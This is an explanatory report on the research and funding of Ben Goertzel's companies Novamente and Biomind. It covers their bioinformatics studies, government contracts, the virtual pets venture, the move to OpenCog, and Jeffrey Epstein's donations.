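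NR3C1 appeared in several analyses, which Huang and colleagues took as a strong hint that the gene played a part in the illness. But these analyses used the same dataset, so a chance pattern could have appeared in all of them. *Glucocorticoid receptor polymorphisms and haplotypes* (Rajeevan, Smith and colleagues, 2007) also reported a link to NR3C1, but its 137 participants came from Wichita, Kansas, the source of the CDC data. The evidence for the other genes was inconsistent, and Huang and colleagues called for replication in large, independent samples.

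Later researchers searched much more of the genome. Schlauch, Khaiboullina and colleagues (2016), in *Genome-wide association analysis identifies genetic variations*, examined more than 900,000 SNPs and identified 442 candidates. Das, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic risk factors for ME/CFS identified using combinatorial analysis*, searched again for combinations of SNPs, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and linked 199 SNPs in 14 genes to the illness. In August 2025 the DecodeME project reported eight regions of the genome associated with the illness, based on genetic data from more than 15,000 patients. The 2006 study, with 43 patients, was far too small to detect the weak effects that most common variants have, so its result is best treated as a hypothesis that has not yet been independently confirmed.

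### Parkinson's disease and genes of unknown function

Smigrodzki, Goertzel and colleagues studied mutations in Parkinson's disease in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy and have their own DNA. Earlier studies had often found no difference in the total number of mutations between patients and healthy people, so the researchers searched for patterns of mutations. *Genetic algorithm for analysis of mutations in Parkinson's disease* (2005) reported several accurate rules from "a very small sample".

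Smigrodzki and colleagues took two precautions against overfitting. They trained the algorithm on all the samples except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the others. They also ran it on shuffled data, where any pattern it finds must be due to chance. These checks make a fluke less likely, but they cannot show whether the samples were typical of people with the disease. The researchers wanted laboratory experiments to follow up the patterns. Four years later, Kirches (2009) wrote in *Do mtDNA mutations participate in the pathogenesis of sporadic Parkinson's disease?* that the effect of scattered, low-level mutations in mitochondria "remained a matter of speculation".

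Biomind also predicted what hundreds of unclassified genes do by comparing their sequences and activity with those of known genes. Its statistical tests suggested the predictions were about 80% accurate, according to LabMedica's *Gene Ontology Database*. Goertzel said the software had linked dozens of little-known genes to programmed cell death. This would be a useful list for biologists to investigate, but no available evidence shows how many of the predictions were right.

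### A student's test of the classifier

In a 2003 project, Pitt applied Novamente's genetic programming to a harder task, telling 14 types of cancer apart. He was not fully independent of the company, since Goertzel proposed the topic and put him in touch with the Novamente team, and a Biomind engineer wrote some of the code. The data came from an earlier study by other researchers and included 16,063 measurements for each tumor. Pitt trained the system on 144 samples and tested it on 54 others.

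The software evolved a separate rule for each cancer type and assigned each sample to the type whose rule gave the highest score. In the longest run, which used 161 selected measurements and took more than 60 hours, it classified 51.9% of the test samples correctly. Random guessing among the 14 types would be right about 7% of the time. But Pitt concluded that the software was not accurate enough for diagnosing patients. Support vector machines also trained much faster, taking 10 to 30 minutes to produce a classifier for all 14 types.

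Pitt may have weakened the system by turning off a feature that carries the best rule into the next generation, so good rules could disappear by chance. His result is not directly comparable with the 95% accuracy that Looks and colleagues reported, because they used a different algorithm and had only two groups to separate. Still, it shows that the classifier could do much worse on a difficult problem with separate test data.

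### How much of the NCE did Biomind use?

Biomind's early software relied directly on the NCE. RNI Miner, an interface to the NCE, combined evolutionary learning with probabilistic reasoning. The classifier that Pitt tested ran inside the NCE, and he suspected that Novamente's other processes were slowing the training. He chose genetic programming partly because its rules resembled the way Novamente stored knowledge, so the rest of the system could in principle reason about them. He also thought the system's ability to use knowledge from biological databases was promising, though it was still under development.

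Biomind's later work seems to have used less of the NCE. Its products included the Mind OS, the NCE's control program, but in 2007 Goertzel and colleagues listed ArrayGenius's methods as genetic programming, kernel methods and biological ontologies, none of which requires an AGI design. The chronic fatigue study used a systematic search, and the lymphoma study used MOSES alone. No available evidence shows that Biomind's products used the NCE's attention economy or the emergent "maps" that Goertzel considered central to general intelligence. Biomind's results therefore provide some evidence about parts of the NCE, but very little about whether the whole design could think.

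Some of Biomind's methods, or at least its name, continued in OpenBiomind, a toolkit for analyzing gene activity and SNPs whose home page was on Google Code, a site for open-source projects. The available evidence does not show when Biomind stopped selling ArrayGenius and GeneGenius, or whether another company bought it.

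## Who paid for the work after the dot-com crash?

Webmind Inc. had raised about $21 million from private investors, but neither of its successors is known to have raised as much. Novamente LLC and Biomind LLC relied on consulting contracts, software sales, donations, small investments and work that people did for shares instead of salaries. Goertzel had planned to fund the AGI work with profits from applications. The applications helped keep a team employed, but no available evidence shows that any product earned a large profit. After 2008, public research grants paid for more of the AGI work.

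### Donations, shares and low costs

The group first sought donations through its nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, which in about June 2001 asked the public for $500,000 by the end of August. The money would cover a year's living expenses for Goertzel and Wang in the United States and 12 engineers and scientists in Belo Horizonte, or about $36,000 each. The institute expected to put a "baby digital mind" on its website by the end of March 2002. It also said that no company should own real AI, though companies could make products with it.

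Donors had to mail a check to Jersey City, because the Real AI Institute could not yet take payments online. American donors also could not be sure their gifts would be tax-deductible. No available evidence shows how much they gave, but it was probably far less than the target, because in February 2002 Goertzel still could not afford to pay new staff.

People who instead joined for shares in Novamente LLC would be first in line for paid jobs if funding came. The shares were a gamble, since the company was making no significant profit. Goertzel thought that someone with 10–15 hours a week could contribute, but he also saw that the work was hard to do part-time and that few people could afford to do it full-time without pay.

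Low costs in Brazil helped more, because most of the Novamente team was there. Goertzel's June 2001 budget for the biology firm works out to about $33,000 a year for each Brazilian engineer, roughly a third of what the same labor cost in the United States.

Goertzel's income came partly from a one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico. The financier Jeffrey Epstein gave the university $100,000 for the fellowship in 2001. In an interview for The Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026), Goertzel said this money saved him from having to get a day job.

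### Customers and contracts

Goertzel says in his CV that Novamente won more than 20 consulting contracts from companies and government agencies. He also lists the main government work of Novamente and Biomind by date, and the table shows the contracts up to 2008. The NIH Clinical Center and NIAID are both part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

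| Customer | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Object Sciences Corporation, largely with US Army intelligence money | 2003–2004 | Language-processing software |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 2003–2004 | Analysis of genetic and clinical data on chronic fatigue syndrome |
| NIH Clinical Center | 2005 | Prototype for extracting information from biomedical abstracts |
| NIAID | 2005–2009 | Software and services for ImmPort, a web portal for immunology data |
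| US Air Force | 2008 | Research on AI agents that play games with people from different cultures |
| IARPA | 2008 | Reasoning about space, time and context to find patterns in large stores of knowledge |

Goertzel's CV also lists data mining for medical, marketing and financial customers, systems for predicting stocks and futures, and language tools for the learning website smart.fm. Conscious Robots' 2008 company profile adds the defense contractors Northrop Grumman and CACI, and smaller firms such as Zero Degrees and Think Passenger. Neither source gives the value of the consulting contracts, so even the well-known clients may have paid for only small projects.

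Goertzel wrote that he had led 15 programmers and scientists and two sales and marketing staff at Novamente. Even at the Brazilian rate in his 2001 budget, 15 full-time technical staff would have cost about $500,000 a year. If most of them worked full-time, Novamente was a real consulting business, though small compared with Webmind, which had 130 employees.

Biomind was smaller still, with seven programmers and biologists and one salesperson. It raised more than $400,000 from angel investors. Goertzel had asked for $1 million in June 2001. Biomind sold ArrayGenius to customers including the NIH and the CDC, but the prices and number of licenses are unknown. The CDC also supplied the data for Biomind's 2006 study of chronic fatigue syndrome. The purchases show that government scientists were willing to try the software, but they are weak evidence of a broad market, because the same few agencies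 also gave Biomind much of its contract work.

### Virtual pets

Virtual pets matched Novamente's business more closely to its research. In September 2007 the company announced a partnership with the Electric Sheep Company, which made add-ons for online worlds such as Second Life. Ward (2007) reported for BBC News in *Online worlds to be AI incubators* that Novamente's software would first control pets, which would get smarter as they interacted with their owners' characters. More sophisticated creatures, such as talking parrots and babies, would come later.

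Goertzel had commercial and scientific reasons for this plan. According to The Escapist, he thought there would be a strong market for smart pets. He also told UgoTrade that virtual pets and babies would have a huge number of people to teach them. In AGISim, Novamente's simulated world, the researchers had to do the teaching. If the plan had worked, customers would have paid the company and also taught its AI.

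Novamente made virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company, according to Goertzel's CV, and developed software called PetBrain to control pets in games. The CV describes PetBrain as "to be launched in an online children's game in April 2010". Goertzel left that wording unchanged, though he updated other parts of the CV as late as 2020. No available evidence shows that the game came out or that the pets earned much money. A Hong Kong government grant allowed the research to continue in another form, paying seven programmers in 2010–2012 to create game characters that OpenCog controlled.

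### From proprietary code to OpenCog

In February 2002 Goertzel gave two reasons for keeping Novamente's code proprietary. He thought business investors were nervous about open-source software, often with good reason, and that secrecy would improve the company's chances of raising money. He also thought running an open-source project would take more time than the team had. He said "a sufficient infusion of dollars" could probably change the team's mind. This was a large shift from the Real AI Institute's appeal less than a year earlier, since a for-profit company now owned the code.

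By 2008 both reasons were weaker. Six years of secrecy had not brought in a major investor, and the Singularity Institute was willing to share the cost of an open project. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a nonprofit concerned with the effects of very advanced AI. According to the Alignment Forum, it and Novamente funded OpenCog in 2008, when Goertzel was also the institute's director of research. OpenCog drew on the NCE's code and design, and its supporters included Google Summer of Code, a program that pays people to work on open-source software.

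Novamente's September 2008 company profile still described the NCE as proprietary and as the technology behind its virtual characters, but the AGI research was moving into the open project, OpenCog. In *Summary R&D Plan for April-July 2009*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2009) planned to make probabilistic reasoning, language software and the control of virtual characters work together inside OpenCog. They left Novamente's and Biomind's consulting work out of the plan, which suggests that they now managed research and commercial projects separately.

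The open project also attracted money that did not depend on selling a product. A group called Enhanced Education gave a grant for AGI research in 2008–2010, and a Chinese science foundation supported work on a humanoid robot at Xiamen University in 2009–2012. Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund supported three OpenCog projects at Hong Kong Polytechnic University between 2010 and 2016, paying for six or seven programmers on each. The fund required an industry sponsor to pay 10% of the cost. Novamente became the sponsor and needed donations to pay its share.

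### Jeffrey Epstein's donations

Some of the donations came from Epstein. Mycroft reported in the South China Morning Post article *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million* that Epstein committed at least $113,000 to support OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. This helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million, or about $1.14 million, in Hong Kong government grants. Epstein's money went to Humanity+, a US nonprofit, which passed it on to Novamente, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026).

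If the HK$8.9 million was the government's 90%, the sponsors had to provide about $127,000, and Epstein's donations could have covered most of it. The donations therefore mattered more to the Hong Kong projects than their size suggests, but they were a much smaller part of Goertzel's funding as a whole. He told The Beachcomber that his AI projects had received tens of millions of dollars over 17 years, perhaps as much as $50 million. Epstein's share was less than 1% of that highest figure, although Goertzel gave no breakdown.

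In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a statement he published in 2026, Goertzel estimated that he had received about $360,000 from Epstein over roughly 17 years, with about $100,000 coming after Epstein's sentencing in 2008 and the rest before. But in the same statement's list of payments, reconstructed mostly from emails, he lists about $260,000 for 2009–2016, and the only earlier item is the $100,000 for the New Mexico fellowship. He may have swapped the two figures, since both versions add up to $360,000.

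The later payments included about $50,000 to support Goertzel while he worked on a book, $100,000 toward the sponsor's share of the Hong Kong grants and $25,000 for an AI laboratory in Ethiopia. He wrote that Epstein never tried to control the research.

University records support the 2001 figure. The Brief's *Epstein’s $100K UNM AI gift prompts scrutiny over funding ties and limits* (2026), which summarizes an October 2026 Santa Fe New Mexican report, describes letters that reserved the gift for AI research at the university. EpsteinWiki (2026), which summarizes the same report, identifies the donor as Epstein's C.O.U.Q. Foundation.

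In 2008 Epstein made a plea deal in Florida that included a charge involving a minor, and he served about 13 months of an 18-month sentence. Goertzel wrote that he had believed, without checking, Epstein's claim that political enemies had framed him. The Beachcomber noted that major news outlets had covered the case at the time. In 2015 an assistant to Epstein suspended a payment because of new publicity about his offenses. Goertzel replied that the publicity was "utterly idiotic", and Epstein approved the payment later that day, according to Yeni Şafak. In his 2026 statement, Goertzel said that he deeply regretted dealing with Epstein and should have looked into his background. Mycroft wrote that no evidence connected Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

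### Did applications pay for AGI research?

In its donation appeal, the Real AI Institute was more cautious than Goertzel, who planned to pay for AGI research out of profits. It warned that commercial projects would probably never be enough, because some of the work needed for a thinking machine might not make money in the short run, and events over the next few years supported that warning.

In 2002 the team split its time between AGI and data-mining products. Goertzel did not say in what proportion, but the split was part of why he expected the system to take several more years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) complained that the progress funded by "minimal revenue" from consulting was far too slow. In the same message, he quoted a draft of the team's book, which said of combining a little research money with income from small businesses, "This is not the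 right way to build a thinking machine." He and his colleagues wanted a small group that worked on AGI full-time.

The team turned to donations again. In December 2004 the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), then the project's nonprofit arm, started a drive to raise $80,000, with the goal of having Novamente control a character in a simulated world by the end of 2005. At the Brazilian rate from 2001, $80,000 would have paid for about two and a half years of one engineer's time. The team's need to ask for such a small sum suggests that its applications were producing little or no spare money. The available evidence doesn't show how much the drive raised, but the team was running simulated-world experiments of this kind by 2006.

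Customers paid for some of the engine, but commercial work also affected which parts got built. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that his teams had implemented about 40% of the design. He said that, apart from the core infrastructure, they had mostly chosen parts that were useful for Novamente's applications rather than those that would make the best platform for AGI.

Neither company's accounts are available, so it is impossible to rule out a profitable year or product, but the evidence suggests that the business covered some of its staff costs and had little left over. Even so, this income helped Novamente keep some of the same people working together for much longer than Webmind, which had spent its investors' money and collapsed within four years.

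The 2008 financial crisis weakened the commercial side. StockMood.com, a website that used AI to judge the mood of financial news, had won a Thomson Reuters award that year. Goertzel wrote that he and his colleagues shut it down after the stock market crashed that fall, because they expected the mood to stay so negative that the product would be useless. He said the crisis was "wreaking havoc" with his small AI businesses, but he gave no figures for lost contracts or jobs.

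Research grants became more important afterward, though contract work continued. Novamente worked on a brain-simulation project for IARPA from 2010 to 2014 as a subcontractor to Lockheed Martin. In 2010 the company could still pay for a little OpenCog work, mainly when a customer's project required improvements to the software. That year Goertzel estimated that fast progress would need a team of 33 people and about $5 million a year in the United States. Five years would cost $25 million, slightly more than Webmind had raised, and he had not found anyone willing to provide it.
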